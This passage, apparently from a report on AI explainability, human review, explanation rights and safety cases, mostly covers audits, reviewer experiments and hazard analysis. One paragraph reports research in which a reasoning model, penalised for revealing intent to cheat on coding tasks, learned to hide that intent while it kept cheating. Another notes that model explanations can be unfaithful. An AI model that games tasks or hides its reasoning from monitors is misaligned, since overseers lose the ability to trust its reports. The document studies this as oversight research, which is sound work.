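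A developer can also mislead an auditor without tampering with anything, by choosing which explanation to show. In the loan example, changing only the reference changed the main reason given, so a lender could pick the reference that gives the reason hardest to dispute. Even interpretable models allow some of this choice, since *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* notes that equally accurate models can have very different graphs.

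Auditors can limit these choices by fixing the method, the reference and the test before they see any results. They should also run the deployed model on real cases themselves rather than rely on the developer's explanations. A model that treats a group unfairly does so in its decisions, so error counts from real cases are much harder to fake than explanations.

### The written reasoning of language models

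Many language models write out their reasoning before they give an answer, such as a recommendation to refuse a disability claim. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the answer. It still looks like the best explanation available, because it is in plain words and comes from the model itself. Delaunay notes that earlier audits often found such explanations plausible to people but unfaithful to the computation behind the answer.

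In Zhang and Coston's tests, for example, the flaw in the child-welfare records often appeared in the newer models' explanations, but their code did not account for it. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have thought the problem was solved.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. Under enough of this pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen an improvement, even though the reasoning had become a worse guide to the model's behaviour. The researchers therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

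Written reasoning is still useful evidence when it reveals a fault. If the reasoning gives a claimant's postcode as a factor in the answer, the assessor can investigate that. If it doesn't mention the postcode, the assessor has learned much less and should test the model by changing only the postcode in a file and comparing the answers. If the answers change but the reasoning never mentions the postcode, the reasoning is unfaithful on that point. The assessor can also edit a step in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same whatever the step contains, it probably didn't depend on that step.

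Some newer models produce no text. Delaunay tested seven that return only a probability for each permitted answer and a confidence score. The confidence score was a fixed rescaling of the highest probability, so it gave users no extra information about how far to trust the answer. These models are fast enough to run hundreds of times on altered copies of a case, which makes attribution methods practical, but a claims officer would have no written reasons for the answer.

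A deployer that plans to rely on a model's written reasoning should ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised that text, because the deployer can't tell from the text alone whether the model has learned to leave things out.

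## Whether explanations help reviewers and the people affected

An explanation has to be useful as well as faithful. Reviewers, the staff who check a model's output before acting on it, need explanations that help them tell good outputs from bad ones. People who have lost a benefit or been turned down for a loan need to know whether the decision was wrong and how to challenge it. Experiments can show whether explanations help reviewers. The explanations that affected people receive depend largely on what the law requires organisations to disclose.

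### An experiment with fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested their eight versions of Shapley values on 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants made 3,735 reviews of cases involving card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw a risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four inputs that contributed most to it and a few short sentences about them. They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence. The same people worked both with and without explanations, so differences in skill between people could not be mistaken for differences between explanations.

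None of the eight versions of the explanation reliably made people more accurate than no explanation. The odds of a correct decision changed by factors of 0.76 to 1.19, and chance could account for all of these differences. Three versions did make people more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly half. The standard computer tests of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

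The accuracy estimates are rough. For one version the factor was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 1.52. If people were right 70% of the time without explanations, the true figure with that version could be anywhere from 62% to 78%. The study therefore makes a dramatic gain unlikely but does not rule out a useful one. Five of its seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Feedzai would presumably prefer to find that explanations work, so its involvement is little reason to doubt a disappointing result.

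### Where explanations have helped

Some experiments have found that explanations help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with a model's advice and 82.7% when the advice came with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that advice alone raised balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3% and that adding explanations did not raise it significantly further.

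Whether an explanation helps may depend on its type. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy even though participants found them harder to understand. Lists of important inputs, the more common type, did not improve it.

Across many experiments, explanations help little or not at all on average. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. They also suggest why results differ so much between tasks. Software computes an explanation from the model's inputs and output, so an ideal reasoner who already had both would learn nothing from it. An explanation can help only people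 who would otherwise miss or misuse some of that information.

How much room there is for help can be estimated before anyone sees an explanation:

room for improvement = R(X) − R(A).

R(X) is the best average score anyone could achieve using all the facts of each case. R(A) is the best average score someone could achieve knowing only the decisions people made without seeing an explanation. If the two are close, people are already using most of the available information.

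Guo and colleagues applied this reasoning to two earlier experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the usable information. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's predictions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to what people had already worked out, and changed accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points.

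This fits the idea that explanations help when they supply something the person lacks. But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so much of the gain may have come from something other than the content of the explanations, such as closer reading. Two experiments on online reviews are also weak evidence about hospitals and courts. It is still sound practice to test reviewers without explanations first, find out what they miss, and choose an explanation that provides it.

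### When the model is wrong

Explanations matter most when the model is wrong, because reviewers then need a reason to reject its advice. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians judged the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some then received advice from deliberately biased models, with image explanations showing that the models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

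The table compares these results with the later melanoma study and an experiment on brain scans. The brain-scan figures come from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rated only eight of its studies (about 16%) at low risk of bias.

| Task | Accuracy with advice alone | Accuracy with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% |
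| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Explanations added between 1 and 3 points in each row, while replacing the ordinary model with a biased one subtracted about 14. The gain with the biased model could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Even at the top of that range, explanations would have recovered less than two-thirds of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost by seeing biased advice.

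Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat higher confidence without higher accuracy as a sign of it. This is a reasonable warning sign, but a direct test has to count how often people follow wrong advice.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, varied the stakes for 52 online participants who diagnosed a made-up disease in computer-generated creatures. They judged 40 images alone and then again with a model that was wrong about 12 of them. One group was told that the disease was life-threatening and had a larger bonus to lose. That group took longer to decide with the model but was no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often. When the model contradicted a correct first answer, the median participant kept that answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes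 group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Professionals judging familiar cases may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will catch errors just because the decision is serious.

Reviewers may also not read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which students would drop out, first alone and then after seeing an AI suggestion. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI alone. The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of those shown it missed it. They concede that they hid it too well, and in that case the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer.

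The more important finding may be that participants spent 46% less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means reviewers look least closely at the cases where they and the model have made the same mistake.

### What a reviewer needs

Organisations often present a human reviewer as the safeguard against a model's errors. Whether the reviewer can catch those errors depends as much on working conditions as on the explanation.

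Reviewers need enough time to check the system's output against the evidence. A caseworker who clears 70 files in a seven-hour day has six minutes for each, which is enough to read a score and a bar chart but not to compare them with a stack of bank statements. Time alone does not guarantee a good review, as Johnson's high-stakes group showed.

Reviewers also need information that the model did not have. If a clerk has entered someone's income wrongly, the score will be wrong, and even a perfectly faithful explanation will attribute it to the incorrect figure. A reviewer cannot find the mistake from the score and explanation alone, but could find it by checking the original payslip or phoning the claimant.

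A reviewer without the authority to overrule the model only passes its output along. Small rules can discourage reviewers from using this authority. If staff can accept an output with one click but must write a page to reject it, many will accept outputs they doubt, especially near the end of a shift. Requiring a short reason for either decision removes that incentive.

Finally, reviewers need feedback. Spillner and colleagues did not tell participants after each case whether they had been right, and many real reviewers aren't told either. A caseworker who never hears what happened in the cases she cleared can't learn which of the model's outputs to distrust.

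### Counting the errors that reviewers catch

Deployers can easily count how often reviewers overrule the model, but this figure is hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that the model is nearly always right or that the reviewers approve everything. Two other rates are more informative: the catch rate c, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers overturn, and the false override rate f, which is the share of correct outputs that they overturn. If a share w of all outputs is wrong, review reduces the number of errors only when

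w × c > (1 − w) × f.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. Reviewers overturn 30 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones, so c is 30% and f is 5%. They have removed 30 errors and added 45, and the system now makes 115 mistakes where the model alone would have made 100. The manager sees 75 overrides and may take them as proof that oversight is working. (If some errors are worse than others, the manager should weight them accordingly.)

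To measure these rates, a deployer has to know which outputs are wrong. It can take old cases whose outcomes are settled, including some that the model got wrong, and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work without letting the results affect anyone. Staff should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests. About 100 wrong outputs are enough to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points.

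If the deployer records the reviewer's own judgement before showing the model's output, it can distinguish a reviewer who gave in to bad advice from one who would have made the same mistake anyway. The deployer can also scramble some of the explanations. If reviewers do just as well with the scrambled ones, they are not using what the real ones contain. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind, in which researchers shuffled the contributions assigned to each input in ten cases without telling the clinicians.

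### The case for proven reliability

Some people conclude that reviewers should worry less about explanations and more about results. Medicine has good precedents for this. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials show that it works, although there is no settled account of how. On this view, a hospital should choose a model that has reduced deaths in a large trial over one that provides explanations.

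The experiments support this view for reviewers, whose accuracy depended far more on the quality of the model's advice than on explanations. But evidence that a model is reliable has to hold where the deployer will use it. A drug works in much the same way in two hospitals, whereas the same sepsis model's thresholds and accuracy varied widely between health systems.

Explanations can help testers predict where a model will fail. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. Using this predictor would improve the model's results on records from the same hospital, but its predictions could be wrong wherever priests visit at different times. The people who build and test a model may therefore gain more from explanations than the clinician who receives its advice.

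The argument from medicine works less well for someone refused a loan. A patient and a doctor want the same outcome, and the patient can usually decline the treatment. A loan applicant did not choose the lender's model and may know that the refusal was based partly on false information. If the applicant can show that the model was wrong about them, its being right about 95% of applicants does not justify the refusal.

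### The right to an explanation

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The leading ruling on what this requires is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too weak. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good.

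The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. People must be able to understand the explanation, because its purpose is to let them put their case and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

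Firms cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming trade secrecy. If a firm thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can also check whether the explanation is true. However, the right can be slow to enforce. An Austrian court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, and the EU court gave its answer in February 2025, sending the case back to Vienna.

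Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier judgment from 2023 about the German credit agency SCHUFA, producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. This makes it harder for a company to escape the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each score.

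The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also covers decisions in which a person plays a real part. When a deployer relies on the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision, anyone who believes the decision significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

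It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet, and a court may have to decide. Its start date was 2 August 2026, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that provisions the July amendment did not postpone apply from that day. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until December 2027 for listed systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it already applies. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the delayed part, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then.

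In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a model was involved. It isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. If the refusal relied on a credit report, another law lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors in it. Neither law requires the lender to have a person reconsider the application.

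### One refusal, three notices

The lender from the earlier example refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 40%. Its model estimates a 70% risk for an applicant with high debt and a missed payment on record. Suppose the applicant made the payment on time, but another bank wrongly recorded it as missed. The lender could explain the refusal in several ways.

| Notice | What the applicant can do |
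|---|---|
| "Your score did not meet our requirements." | Complain, without knowing what to dispute |
| "Main reasons: level of debt; payment history." | Order a credit report and look for mistakes, without knowing whether correcting one would change the decision |
| "We counted a missed car-loan payment in March. Without it, your estimated risk would have been 30%, below our limit of 40%." | Send a bank statement showing the payment and ask for a new decision |

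All three notices are true, but only the third identifies something the applicant can disprove and shows that disproving it would reverse the refusal. A lender trying to help might instead advise the applicant to reduce their debt, which is useful for a future application but would direct them away from the mistake in this one.

People may challenge a decision even when the data behind it is correct. A loan applicant who missed a payment while in hospital may accept that the record is accurate but argue that it is weak evidence of whether they will repay. The applicant needs someone who can consider that argument and override the score. In the EU, the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention in many automated decisions.

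The person who hears the appeal is as open to automation bias as any other reviewer. A lender can reduce the risk by having that person read the applicant's evidence and record a view before seeing the score. It should also track how many appeals succeed and why, since each success reveals an error the lender might otherwise have missed. A small number of appeals is not evidence that the refusals were right, because people who receive the first notice have little to base an appeal on.

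## Finding hazards and arguing that a system is safe

In hazard analysis, a team works out which harms a system could cause and how, then sets requirements to prevent them. The team does this before anyone relies on the system, whereas human review and appeals catch errors one decision at a time, after the model has produced its output. The team can then use the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

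### Why safety engineers start from harm

A system can have a very good average record and still be dangerous in particular situations. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Yet in November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

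Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, so they added nothing to its injury-crash rate. But a hazard is a state that can lead to harm under some conditions, so a car in a closed lane is a hazard even when no worker is there.

A short run of harmless incidents is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). If each entry had a one-in-fifty chance of injuring someone, the chance of 13 entries without an injury would still be 77%.

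The average also groups together people who face different risks. Passengers and other drivers gain most from fewer crashes, while a car in a closed lane mainly endangers the road crew. The average still matters, because people who can't take a driverless car may take a human-driven one and be more likely to crash. But a figure for all driving may not hold on freeways, and California's order covers only the roads where the hazard arose.

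### Failure mode analysis

The older way to look for hazards is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list each part of a system, the ways it can fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. For a hospital alert, one entry might be a loose sensor that records a normal heart rate for a sick patient. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces such methods to military technology in the 1940s and the Apollo programme.

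Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. As with the risk matrices described earlier, a severe, rare failure can get the same score as a mild, frequent one.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding the effects of broken parts. It is less useful when every part works as intended but the combination causes harm, which became more common as engineers added software to their systems.

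### System-theoretic process analysis

In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different account of accidents. In her account, safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how well people, software and organisations control one another. She and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which applies this idea to finding hazards.

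Rismani and colleagues used STPA on a model from a Dutch hospital that predicts sepsis in preterm infants before clinicians suspect it. The hospital was running the model without showing staff its alerts. The example below takes its losses from their study but is set in a hypothetical ward where staff receive the alerts.

The analysis begins with losses, meaning harm to something people value. Rismani and colleagues list death or injury, wasted staff time, damage to a physician's reputation and loss of privacy. Late treatment or unnecessary antibiotics can harm an infant.

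The team then identifies hazards that could lead to those losses. It considers only states that the ward has some control over, such as these three:

- H1: an infant with sepsis goes untreated after early signs have appeared in its record.
- H2: an infant without sepsis receives antibiotics.
- H3: staff receive more alerts than they can check.

Inverting each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy. For H1, the constraint might be that a clinician examines every flagged infant within 30 minutes.

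The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the process and what information they rely on. The table describes the ward's diagram in words, starting with the most powerful controller.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ward managers | Set the threshold, staffing and response procedure | Monthly report on alerts |
| Alert software | Sends and repeats alerts | Vital signs, test results, and a click when someone closes an alert |
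| Physician | Orders tests; starts and stops antibiotics | Alerts, test results and the nurse's observations |
| Nurse | Examines the infant, takes blood and gives drugs | The infant's condition |

Every controller also has a process model, which is its picture of what is going on. A physician's process model includes beliefs about what an alert means. Hospital policy can change the order of control. Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital requires physicians to follow an alert, the software in effect controls the treatment, even if the hospital calls the alert advice.

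The team then asks how each control action could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities: nobody takes the action, someone takes it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.

| | Software sends an alert | Physician gives antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No alert for an infant whose record shows signs of sepsis (H1) | No antibiotics for an infant with sepsis who still looks well (H1) |
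| Unwanted | An alert for a healthy infant when staff are already overloaded (H3) | Antibiotics for an infant without sepsis, because of the alert alone (H2) |
| Wrong time | An alert hours after the first signs (H1) | Antibiotics only once the infant is visibly ill (H1) |
| Wrong duration | An alert that stops repeating before anyone has examined the infant (H1) | Antibiotics that continue after tests have ruled out sepsis (H2) |

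The context matters in every cell because giving antibiotics is the right action for one infant and a hazard for another. The ward could not work out what to prevent from a list of errors without their circumstances.

### A correct alert and a late treatment

The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe action. Suppose the model correctly flags an infant at 3 a.m. The physician has already examined six flagged infants that night and found nothing wrong. This one looks well too, because the alert is meant to come before obvious symptoms. She assumes the alert is another false alarm and closes it. The software records this as a response and stops repeating the alert, and by morning the infant is seriously ill.

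An accuracy test would record the alert as a true positive, and the managers' report would show that a physician responded within a minute. Such a night is plausible. If only one alert in eight were correct, as with the first Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan, six in a row would be false about 45% of the time.

STPA looks for causes in the controllers' beliefs, procedures and feedback, and the team writes a requirement for each.

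| Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The physician thinks that a flagged infant should look ill | The message explains that the infant may still look well, and lists the tests to order |
| Earlier false alarms lead her to expect another | Managers choose a threshold that produces no more than three alerts a night on average |
| The software treats a closed message as a response | The alert stays open until someone records an examination, and goes to a second physician after 30 minutes |
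| Managers see how quickly staff close alerts | The monthly report gives the time from alert to antibiotics for every infant with sepsis |

Requirements can create new hazards. A higher threshold means more missed cases, and sending alerts to a second physician gives that physician more to check. The team therefore has to repeat the analysis on the changed system, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains.

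### STPA on AI systems

Besides the sepsis alert, Rismani and colleagues analysed a model that sets insulin doses and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps of STPA applied to all three. The causes they found included missing feedback between the people who assemble data and the people who train models. They also found a type of cause they consider specific to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system does faster than anyone updates its safeguards.

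One hazard in the Dutch project was that the training data might include information that existed only because a physician already suspected sepsis. Researchers in Michigan suspected the same flaw in the first Epic model, years after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. A team can identify this problem through hazard analysis while it is still choosing its data. The example doesn't prove that STPA would have caught the problem at Epic, because Rismani and colleagues relied partly on a published account of the Dutch project and could draw on what others had learned about such models.

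Their study shows that people can apply STPA to AI, but it has no accident records for checking whether the lists of hazards were complete. The results depend on the analyst, since one researcher did most of the work on each case. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people analyse the same system and compare their lists. They also concede that describing every relationship as control and feedback does not suit colleagues who make decisions together.

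*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier applications and proposes DeepSTPA, which extends the analysis to the stages of a model's development and the layers of a neural network. It compares DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system. The extra detail can help to locate the source of a fault, but it also means more work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* notes that STPA already takes a lot of expert labour and is used mainly in fields such as aviation, and proposes using language models to help. A language model could quickly suggest hundreds of unsafe actions for the ward, but someone who knows the night shift would still have to judge which ones are realistic.

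Supply chains make the control structure harder to draw. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves messages about deadlines and late nights, a second classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply based on that classification. The result is a formal report to the employer about a moment of stress. Different organisations may run these components, and each sees only its own, so a deployer may be unable to draw the control structure unless its contracts oblige suppliers to provide the information.

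### Linking measurements to harm

Hazard analysis also helps in choosing what to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking every ethics measurement to the part of the system it describes, the attribute it captures, the hazard it signals and the harm that could follow. A criterion sets the value at which the attribute becomes a hazard. The table applies this approach to the hospital ward and to a welfare model like Amsterdam's, using invented criteria.

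| Component | Attribute | Measure and criterion | Hazard | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's use of the alert | Speed of response | Time from alert to examination; 95% within 30 minutes | An infant with sepsis goes untreated | Death or injury |
| The welfare model's output | Distribution of wrong flags | Gap in false positive share; at most 2 percentage points | Officials needlessly investigate one group more often | Delayed payments and loss of privacy |

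The researchers reviewed 791 measures from 257 papers and found most of these links missing. Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion. More than half assessed the model, and few covered interactions between parts of a system. No one had traced a measurement of a single component to harm that users experienced.

The papers are mostly computing research from 2017 to 2023, so they may not reflect what hospitals or companies measure in practice. Even so, the missing criteria matter because a deployer that borrows a measure from these papers will have to set the limit itself.

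### The parts of a safety case

A hazard analysis produces lists, but someone still has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. In a safety case, the developer or deployer explains why they think it is, in a form that others can check. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that British nuclear operators began writing safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil, railway and, most recently, high-rise housing industries adopted safety cases after disasters of their own. Regulators in these industries set goals and let operators choose how to meet them, so operators have to show that their choices are good enough.

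*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "staff act on alerts in time". Evidence is a record that people can trust, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A safety case also depends on assumptions. A defeater is anything that would give a reader reason to stop believing a claim.

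The table is a small safety case for the hospital ward, using invented results. Its argument is that the hazard analysis found every serious hazard and that the three supporting claims show the ward has each one under control.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim: the alert is acceptably safe for preterm infants on this ward | The hazard analysis and the three claims below | The analysis found every serious hazard | An incident of a kind that the analysis left out |
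| The alert gives enough warning of sepsis (H1) | In a silent trial, it flagged 48 of 60 infants with sepsis at least six hours before a physician suspected it | Future infants resemble those in the trial | The hospital changes its monitors, and the scores shift |
| Staff act on alerts in time (H1, H3) | In a pilot, staff examined 190 of 200 flagged infants within 30 minutes | Night staffing stays the same | All 200 alerts came during the day |
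| Alerts do not cause needless treatment (H2) | Antibiotic use among infants without sepsis did not rise in the pilot | The pilot was large enough to reveal a rise | Staff recorded doubtful cases as sepsis |

If all 200 alerts came during the day, the ward would no longer have evidence that staff respond quickly at night, though they might. It should not use the alert at night until it has that evidence.

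The table omits what may be the most serious defeater, which is that physicians may take the absence of an alert as a sign that an infant is well. The software missed 12 of the 60 infants with sepsis. Those 12 are no worse off if physicians watch every infant as closely as before, but physicians who rely on the alert may treat them later than they would have without it. The silent trial could not reveal this delay because nobody saw the alerts. The pilot might, if the ward recorded how long infants who were never flagged waited for treatment.

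Waymo's experience in 2026 shows how events can defeat a safety claim. After its cars entered construction zones on 18 May, restrictions and corrective actions followed, according to KQED. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that in June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars, some of which had driven past ramp-closure signs. By returning to the freeways, Waymo implicitly claimed that these measures had worked, and the incidents in November were strong evidence against that claim.

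Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, its second halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Two further recalls followed the ban (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*), one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, so the company must now provide evidence for a claim that incidents involving its cars have already contradicted.

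### Safety cases for machine learning

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning model. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: identify how the model could contribute to each hazard.
2. Requirements: turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Data: show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
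4. Learning: justify how the team trained the model.
5. Verification: test the model against its requirements.
6. Deployment: show that it still meets them inside the working system.

Habli and colleagues show how to derive requirements from hazards, using the example of a satellite service that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the satellite service must detect 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres and report it within three hours of its start. Another is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist, so false alerts must be no more frequent than with an existing service, which averages 52 a month. Testing the model on stored images could check the detection rate but not the three-hour limit, which also depends on when the satellite passes over and how quickly the ground station forwards the alert.

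Their most informative example is a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous. The researchers checked for this and found that the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases (756 of 2,160), compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. They then retrained it with a penalty for such changes:

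loss = E[(Q* − Q)²] + λ₁ max(|Q| − Q_max, 0) + λ₂ max(|V| − 0.75, 0).

Q is the model's estimate of how good a dose is in the long run, and Q* is the target for that estimate. The first term makes the estimates more accurate, and the second stops them from growing too large. The third term, which is new, penalizes large changes in dose. V is the change from the previous dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute. Changes of up to 0.75 add no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the size of the change. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

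Large changes fell to 8% of cases after the model was retrained with the size of the dose change added to its inputs. That is a big improvement, but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The comparison used past cases, so it can't show whether patients would do better. Starting from a hazard was still valuable, because nothing in the original training objective discouraged sudden changes.

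UL 4600 is a standard for driverless vehicles, first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It requires a safety case but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no design. It gives developers long lists of topics and known pitfalls to address. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that warn, once the vehicles are in service, that a claim in the safety case may be false. Entries into closed lanes are a good indicator because they can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

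The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, published by the York group in 2025, adds layers above the model. The top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. It claims, among other things, that no group bears risk without benefiting, though this may not hold for some groups, such as freeway construction crews. The next layer is an argument about the whole system in its setting, supported by arguments about the models inside it.

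Practice often differs from the official procedure. In one intensive care unit, the rules required nurses to have a written prescription before giving an infusion. In emergencies, doctors sometimes told nurses to start the infusion and wrote the prescription afterwards. Software that blocked infusions without a written prescription would enforce the rule but could delay an urgent drug. Habli and colleagues use the case to argue that developers should study how staff actually work before automating any of their tasks.

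The BIG paper illustrates each layer with a different system, from aircraft to a robot that helps people dress, rather than following one system through every layer. It therefore shows how the parts could fit together, but not that a developer can complete them all at reasonable cost. Habli and colleagues call for case studies on real systems.

It is harder to argue that general-purpose models are safe, because their developers don't know every use in advance. *Safety Cases* (2024) set out 16 example arguments that an advanced AI system is safe, and rated each for practicality, strength and whether it would still work for much more powerful systems. No argument received the highest rating on all three criteria.

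Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for AI safety cases. They explain that the older approach needs changing because developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities after training it, whereas engineers design a reactor to a specification. A supplier may also update a model without telling the deployer, whose safety evidence then describes an earlier version. One template is for situations with no agreed right answer, where the best available argument may be that the system is no worse than what it replaces. Waymo's comparison with human drivers has this form. Lee and colleagues warn that the people or systems used for comparison were often never formally certified as safe.

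### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so and give too little weight to signs of danger. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in STPA.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her view. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that work on its safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

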